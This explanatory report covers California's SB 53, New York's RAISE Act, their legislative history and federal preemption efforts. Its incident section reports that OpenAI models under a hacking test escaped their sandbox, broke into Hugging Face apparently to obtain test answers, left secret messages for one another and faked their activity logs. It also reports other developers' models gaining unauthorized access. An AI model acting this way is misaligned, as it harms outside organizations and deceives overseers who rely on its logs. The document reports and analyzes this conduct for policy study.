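# California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the fight over state AI safety laws

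## How did California and New York come to pass these laws?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models to publish how they guard against catastrophes and to report serious incidents to the state. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Kathy Hochul, New York's governor and also a Democrat, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19. No other US state had passed a law on the catastrophic risks of such models.

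The laws concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

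States acted because Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI had addressed these models, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised in 2024 to test their models and adopt safety protocols, but no US statute required them to keep those promises. The lack of a federal law on frontier models also meant there was none to preempt, or override, what a state might pass. California had unusual reach because, by Newsom's count, it was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

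### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, carried in 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It went well beyond either of the present laws. According to *SB 53* (2025), a September 11 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the earlier bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill forbade release if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have updated the bill's scope by regulation, and operators of large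 computing clusters would have had to determine whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

The vetoed bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm from models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offenses.

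The bill passed the Assembly 49–15. According to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), Elon Musk supported it and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic congresswoman from San Francisco, criticized it as a danger to innovation. Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024) lists OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among the bill's Silicon Valley opponents.

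Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards even to a large system's basic functions, regardless of where the model was used, and for lacking an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

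His objection to size thresholds did not last. SB 53, which he signed a year later to the day, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test. But its duties are far lighter, which suggests that the governor cared more about the burden on developers than about where the law set its threshold.

### The working group's argument

After the veto, Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report on June 17, 2025.

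*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) warns that rules based on thin evidence may turn out useless, while a state that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared when capabilities jump. It therefore favors rules that generate evidence, under the motto "trust but verify". It argues that developers know the most about their own models, so the law should draw on that knowledge and make them publish it. At the time they published little. On an index of 14 major developers, the average score was 31% for openness about risk mitigations and 15% for openness about the effects of models once in use.

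The case for verifying rests largely on history. Tobacco companies suppressed research on their products, and oil companies documented climate risks internally without fully sharing what they knew. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company with a commercial interest in a product should not be the only judge of its dangers, though they do not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They want outside evaluators, protected by a legal safe harbor because companies' terms of service often forbid the testing evaluators do. They suggest protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous but legal conduct, such as releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. They also recommend incident reports, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, and thresholds that the state can revise.

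The group endorsed no bill, but it found that the evidence of risk had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because the company could not rule out the need for them.

### What went into SB 53 and what came out

Wiener's new bill was modest at the start of 2025, with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), but the bill did not yet contain any of its main duties. On July 9, three weeks after the working group reported, Wiener announced amendments that made it a transparency bill. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented the amendments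 as turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law and putting all the companies on the same footing.

A week later an Assembly committee added yearly third-party audits despite the industry's renewed objections, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The audits were to start in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of July 16 describes the bill at its strongest. By September 5 lawmakers had weakened it to address opponents' concerns. The table compares the two versions. In it, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

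| The working group's recommendation | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish risks and safeguards | A safety protocol in "specific detail"; public assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models | A frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer describes its approach to catastrophic risk; summaries on internal use go to the state in confidence |
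| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits; developers disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments |
| Broader whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general; any unauthorized access to weights counts, as does loss of control that damages property | To the Office of Emergency Services; unauthorized access and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury |
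| Thresholds the state can revise | The attorney general may redefine which developers the law covers | The Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Safe harbor for outside researchers | None | None |

Lawmakers also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They broadened the law in one respect, by lowering the number of deaths or injuries that makes a risk catastrophic from more than 100 to more than 50. Overall, the changes kept the publication requirements but weakened the state's ability to check compliance. Under the signed law, the state can penalize a large developer for making false statements or breaking its own framework, but it has no auditor to report violations and depends on insiders and the companies' own reports.

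Anthropic, one of the leading developers, publicly supported SB 53. In a letter reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company said that it would rather have a federal law but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the technical mandates in SB 1047. It also argued that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and its main rivals already did, and that without such a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programs. Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears on the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents.

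The trade groups spoke for much of the rest of the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. They wanted it to follow the risk of a model rather than the size of its developer, and here they could quote the working group, which had warned that revenue-style thresholds would miss small companies such as DeepSeek of China. They also asked for:

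- 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty;
- an end to the special whistleblower rules, which they thought existing labor law made unnecessary;
- a clear statement that a developer does not answer for models that others have substantially modified;
- more flexible deadlines, and enforcement only against material failures.

The Chamber of Progress, another industry association, opposed the bill outright. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said the bill would divert companies from real harms by making them prepare for hypothetical ones. These late demands failed, and lawmakers voted on the text of September 5, which passed the Assembly 59–7 and the Senate 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

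In *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom said he signed the bill because there were no national AI safety standards and because the working group's report provided what he called a roadmap. He wrote that if the federal government later adopted standards at least as protective, California should align with them so that companies would not face duplicate rules. The working group's three leaders gave the law a measured endorsement, saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

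### The RAISE Act and Hochul's rewrite

New York's legislature had by then passed a tougher bill. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act, and both houses approved it on June 12, 2025. Like SB 1047, it contained an outright prohibition. A developer could not deploy a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which compares the two states' bills. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill narrowed the prohibition by requiring that the harm be a probable consequence of the developer's actions and one that the developer could reasonably have prevented.

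The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer transfers a frontier model's abilities to a smaller one, if the distillation cost at least $5 million. Developers had to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same maximums SB 1047 would have allowed for a model with $100 million in computing costs.

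A New York governor can agree with the legislature on changes to a bill, sign it as it stands, and have the legislature pass the changes afterwards as chapter amendments. Hochul tried to use this process to rewrite the RAISE Act completely. Her first proposal was nearly identical to SB 53, she treated it as her best offer, and the talks stalled for a time, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, by the lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025), quotes her objection in the approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and adds that technology companies had pressed their views on her aggressively.

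The legislators won back several points. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must report once they reasonably believe that one has occurred. Their safety plans must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million, although Hochul reportedly wanted a flat limit of $1 million. But the legislators lost the ban on unsafe releases, and the law now covers companies based on their revenue instead of their spending. City & State New York noted that this switch leaves out AI startups with billions in venture capital and few sales, as well as Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenues.

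Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The bill with the agreed changes reached the legislature on January 6, 2026, and the amendments became law that year.

### A watering-down or a common standard

Many observers saw both laws as a retreat. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) wrote that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53. Berman and Oberfield judged that New York's law went no further in substance than California's. Both are weaker than the earlier drafts. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would have stopped a company from releasing a model that was too dangerous. Under the laws that passed, a company may release such a model if it discloses what it has assessed and follows its own published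 framework.

The defense of this outcome is that the two states now require largely the same thing. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. The working group had urged states to harmonize their rules to spare developers needless cost. A company can write one framework for both states, and incident procedures built around New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day deadline as well. Gounardes called New York's law "the strongest law in the country", which was true of its reporting deadline and fines, although only California had a comparable law.

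The realistic alternative to a weaker law may also have been no law at all, since Newsom had already vetoed one bill of this kind and Hochul could have done the same. This explains the loss of the release bans better than the loss of California's audits. Newsom's own experts had recommended outside verification, the audits would not have begun until 2030, and they would have checked companies only against rules the companies had written themselves.

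## What do the laws require, and did they cover the first serious incident?

The two laws share most of their wording. The table compares the text of SB 53, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which includes the chapter amendments. Hochul signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

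| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of frontier models, with the heaviest duties on large frontier developers | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York; university research is exempt |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers publish how they "approach" ten topics | Large developers publish "in detail" how they "handle" the same ten |
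| Report on each new model | Published no later than the model's release | The same |
| Risk from internal use | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Summary to the new oversight office every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
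| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general; the oversight office can fine companies that fail to register |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

A large developer's main duty is to write a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the capabilities at which the developer would consider a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies at that point, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the risks of using the developer's own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material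 change within 30 days. Both states leave it to each company to set its own capability thresholds and safeguards.

A smaller developer's report on a new model need only give facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

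Only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking these rules. Companies with lower revenue that train frontier models must still report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but neither law sets a penalty if they violate these requirements. For any large frontier developer, a $1 million fine is small, at less than 0.2% of yearly revenue.

New York has gone further than California in building an institution. Its office in the Department of Financial Services will register large frontier developers and publish a list of them. A developer must name its contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. It must renew the filing every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office can also make rules requiring further reports, for example on what a company learned after an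 incident. California gave no agency a comparable power.

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind in 2026, and its SB 315 goes further mainly by requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois also has stronger whistleblower rules than California, but the anonymous internal channel and monthly updates it describes are already in SB 53.

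### Four kinds of incident

Developers in both states must report a "critical safety incident", which the laws define in the same words. It means any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
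4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require harm to have occurred, partly because of late changes to SB 53. Only the fourth can serve as an early warning, and it has several conditions.

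### The Hugging Face incident

The definition faced its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to do this. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing.

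Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, including the already public GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for a legislative hearing.

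New York's law had not yet taken effect, so only California's could have applied. At the hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later added that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

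This is clearly right for three of the four categories, because the incident killed and injured no one and the damage came nowhere near $1 billion. The committee's background paper describes the reporting duty as if it covered only death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion. It omits the fourth category, the only one under which OpenAI might have had to report.

Two lawyers at LawAI, a legal research institute, tested the incident against that fourth category. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found the answer "far from clear", because an incident has to meet every one of its conditions:

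- **Deception of the developer.** The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behavior.** OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking within a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, so this condition was arguably met.
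- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking ability raises the potential for harm, but so do most improvements in AI models, and this incident was a long way from mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

The second condition excludes only evaluations designed to draw out deception of the developer, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously one of those. KQED read the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

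The evidence on the first condition also changed after Snow testified. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI systems, published an investigation based on access OpenAI had granted them. According to Mission Local, they found that the AI agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is much closer to deceiving a developer than breaking out of a test environment is. That leaves the third condition as the strongest ground for the state's position. Even on that condition there would have been an argument against OpenAI, since SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but the incident was not large enough.

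Earlier drafts of both laws would have come closer to covering the incident. The July 2025 version of SB 53 covered a loss of control that damaged property. Before Hochul rewrote it, New York's bill covered critical failures of a developer's technical or administrative controls, according to the National Law Review. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information. The law requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public would not have seen the report, because SB 53 exempts it from public records requests, and would have learned only what the state put in a yearly summary that names no companies. LaRoche (2026) argues in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws also fail to specify what investigation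 should follow a report or what evidence the company must preserve.

The public's information came from the companies themselves, and OpenAI limited it. Mission Local reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened his own investigation.

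After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its past cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. Meta disclosed similar behavior, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require the companies to report any of these incidents.

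### Are the companies complying?

An incident that falls outside the reporting rule can still lead to a penalty, because a large developer must follow its own framework. The first public accusation of this kind came in February 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI denied it. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle because the company wrote the framework and holds most of the evidence about whether it complied.

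Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

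SB 53 gives strong whistleblower protections to the employees it covers. They may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. If an employee later sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

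The word "illusion" somewhat overstates the gap. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place, so an engineer outside the safety team can still report a violation of the act. But that engineer has no special protection for reporting something dangerous but legal, and the Hugging Face incident shows how much can fall into that category. New York's law offers less protection. The original bill banned retaliation, according to the National Law Review, but the amended text no longer contains that ban.

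Companies must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, companies have a reason to do fewer assessments or make them less rigorous. They consider internal use increasingly important because developers will often run their most capable models in-house, with fewer safeguards, before anyone outside has seen them.

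### The defense of starting with transparency

Supporters of SB 53 reply that it was never meant to be final. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends it with the working group's argument that early rules should produce the evidence for later ones. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead that group, co-wrote the report, so this is partly a defense by the law's own architects. Singer and colleagues concede that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

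People with less of a stake in the law also support the argument. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Newsom's office made a similar point in September, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

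That is only partly true. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the three definitions that determine which companies the law covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definition of a critical safety incident, which let the Hugging Face breach go unreported, is not on the list. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act, but its first report is not due until 2028.

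A problem for the evidence-gathering argument is that in its first year the law did not compel disclosure of the most informative event. The best reply is that the system is still new. California's first public summary of incident reports is due in 2027, and the state may have learned something from the confidential summaries on internal use. But improving the law with evidence requires a reporting threshold low enough to collect that evidence. Arnold and Llerena propose asking whether an event is unexpected, reveals dangerous capabilities or exposes a security failure, instead of waiting for injuries. They would also give the state investigative powers and relax deadlines for all but the most severe cases.

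### Proposals to strengthen the laws

OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes. On August 21, 2026, it called on California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

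This was a considerable change of position. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and supported it only after Newsom had signed it. The company then backed the New York and Illinois laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, found OpenAI's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to many policymakers.

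Others suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that costly monitoring rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he said the rules might still be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state regulation a year earlier, when it warned Newsom that young companies often cannot afford to comply. The objection has limited force as long as the heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue, but it would be stronger if California extended them to smaller companies.

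OpenAI's request came in the last days of the legislative session. California did enact two laws on AI auditing that year, summarized in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors that companies may hire, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors starting in 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

On September 18 Newsom issued executive order N-9-26, which told state agencies to speed up the implementation of the audit laws. It also gave them until November 16 to draft recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting. Newsom released the results two days after that deadline. As Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes them, they include:

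- baseline safety standards and independent oversight for all AI developers;
- independent testing while a model is in training, before release and in use;
- state authority to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency;
- wider incident reporting, and outside verification of the measures that contain a model;
- power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

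These changes would do much more than fix the incident definition. They would bring back outside checks and a shutdown power, both from the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and would let the state order a shutdown. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so others will decide. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

Bills followed in early December. Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker announced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap the share of computing capacity that the largest AI companies could devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill targets the five fastest-moving companies, which would file monthly safety reports for independent verification. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, though it now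 receives incident reports and has no power to tell a developer what it may build. Another bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

Neither bill is likely to change the rules soon. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, and Moses notes that an earlier start normally requires a two-thirds vote.

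## What has Washington done to override the state laws?

By early December 2026 Washington had overridden neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act. Congress rejected one attempt at preemption in July 2025 and dropped another that December. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to fight state AI laws with lawsuits and funding conditions, but he could not cancel those laws himself. In 2026 the effort returned to Congress, where the main House bill would set federal safety rules and remove much of the states' power to write their own.

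### The case for one national rule

The most common argument for overriding state laws is about cost. An AI company sells the same model in every state, so it may have to build the model to meet the strictest state's rules, and its lawyers have to keep track of every state's rules. One sponsor of the House's FRONTIER Act contrasts uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

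This is a weak argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act as they stand. Three states have frontier AI laws, the texts overlap heavily, and startups with little revenue are exempt from the main duties. The argument becomes stronger if the states' requirements diverge. Illinois already requires audits, and California's proposed cap on computing power for self-improving AI would affect how a company builds its models for the whole country.

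Supporters of preemption also point out that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. They argue that California's legislature should not set the rules for a product used across the country when only roughly one American in nine lives in the state. The states reply that they have long regulated goods that cross their borders, and that courts generally allow this if the laws treat local and out-of-state businesses alike.

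The national security argument for overriding state laws is better. The federal government has classified information on biological weapons and cyberattacks that a state emergency office lacks, and it has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. This is a reason to pass a federal law, but it does not explain why state laws should be overridden before one exists.

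Almost every version of the case for overriding state laws includes the claim that Chinese rivals will catch up if American developers spend time on compliance. Publishing a safety framework is unlikely to slow down a company with $500 million in revenue by much, especially since the leading developers were already doing so before the law required it. The worry would be more serious for rules that limit how a company trains its models.

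The states' main answer is that there is no federal law for theirs to conflict with. They have also prepared for one by letting the state, under both laws, recognize a federal incident-reporting standard that is equivalent to or stricter than its own. A developer that follows the federal standard then satisfies the state's reporting duty. In SB 53 this clause applies only to incident reports, so a developer would still have to publish its framework under California law unless the state acted on Newsom's call to align with federal standards.

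### The moratorium and the defense bill

Congress first tried to block the state laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Senate rules keep most provisions without a budgetary purpose out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. A state that took a share of $500 million in new funds would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

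Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Blackburn withdrew her support within days, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. If the House version had become law, California could have passed SB 53 that September but could not have enforced it until 2035.

House leaders tried again in November, this time through the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for it, and the final text contained no preemption. Supporters still had not agreed on what the federal standard would be.

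### What Trump's order can and cannot do

Trump signed his executive order on December 11, 2025, within days of that failure. A president can direct federal agencies, but an executive order does not by itself displace a state law. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. The order therefore works through several indirect routes:

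- The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and did so in January 2026. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations.
- The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to list "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that makes models alter truthful outputs, or that forces developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
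- States with laws on the list would lose access to part of a $42.45 billion federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices does so.

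Being on the Commerce Department's list doesn't affect a law's validity. The funding conditions put real pressure on states, but a state could argue in court that Congress never attached them to the money. The Federal Communications Commission would have to show that statutes written for telephone, broadcasting and similar services give it power over AI models. Lawsuits are therefore the most direct threat, but each needs a legal theory that applies to the law it challenges.

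The interstate commerce argument against SB 53 looks weak. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though most of the farmers who bore its costs were in other states. SB 53 likewise applies the same rules to developers inside and outside California.

The First Amendment theory is more promising because SB 53 mostly regulates what companies must publish. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. California could answer that a developer's safety procedures are facts about a product, which the state has more power to make companies disclose. But a framework also contains judgments about which risks are catastrophic and how likely they are, and a court might treat those as opinions.

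### The Colorado case

The Justice Department first targeted a different state law, Colorado's SB 24-205. Passed in 2024, it required developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Trump's order had singled it out as a law that might force models to give false answers. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, and the department intervened on xAI's side later that month.

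The department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The law counted unequal effects on groups defined by traits such as race and sex as discrimination. The department argued that this pushed companies to adjust results by race and sex to avoid liability. The law also exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which the department saw as favoring some groups over others.

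Colorado agreed to hold off enforcement, and in May, before the court had ruled on this argument, its legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. That gave the administration much of what it wanted, but the lawsuit was only one reason for the change. Governor Jared Polis had openly expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it once.

The case is of little use against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither law regulates discrimination, so the equal protection argument does not apply to them. As of early December 2026, almost a year after the order, no federal suit against either law was publicly known, and New York's law had not yet taken effect.

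### The bills in Congress

The order also required White House advisers to draft a federal law. The result, a framework of recommendations to Congress, came out on March 20, 2026. Later proposals differ from it mainly in what they would give the public in return for limiting the states. The table shows how each would affect the two laws.

| Proposal | Limit on the states | Effect on SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Federal safety rules |
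|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework (March) | No regulation of AI development | Displaces most of both | No equivalent duties for frontier developers |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | No laws that specifically regulate model development, for three years | Replaces both with a federal version | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits, whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | No new duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, with no end date | Displaces the main duties of both | Much the same without whistleblower protection, plus emergency orders |
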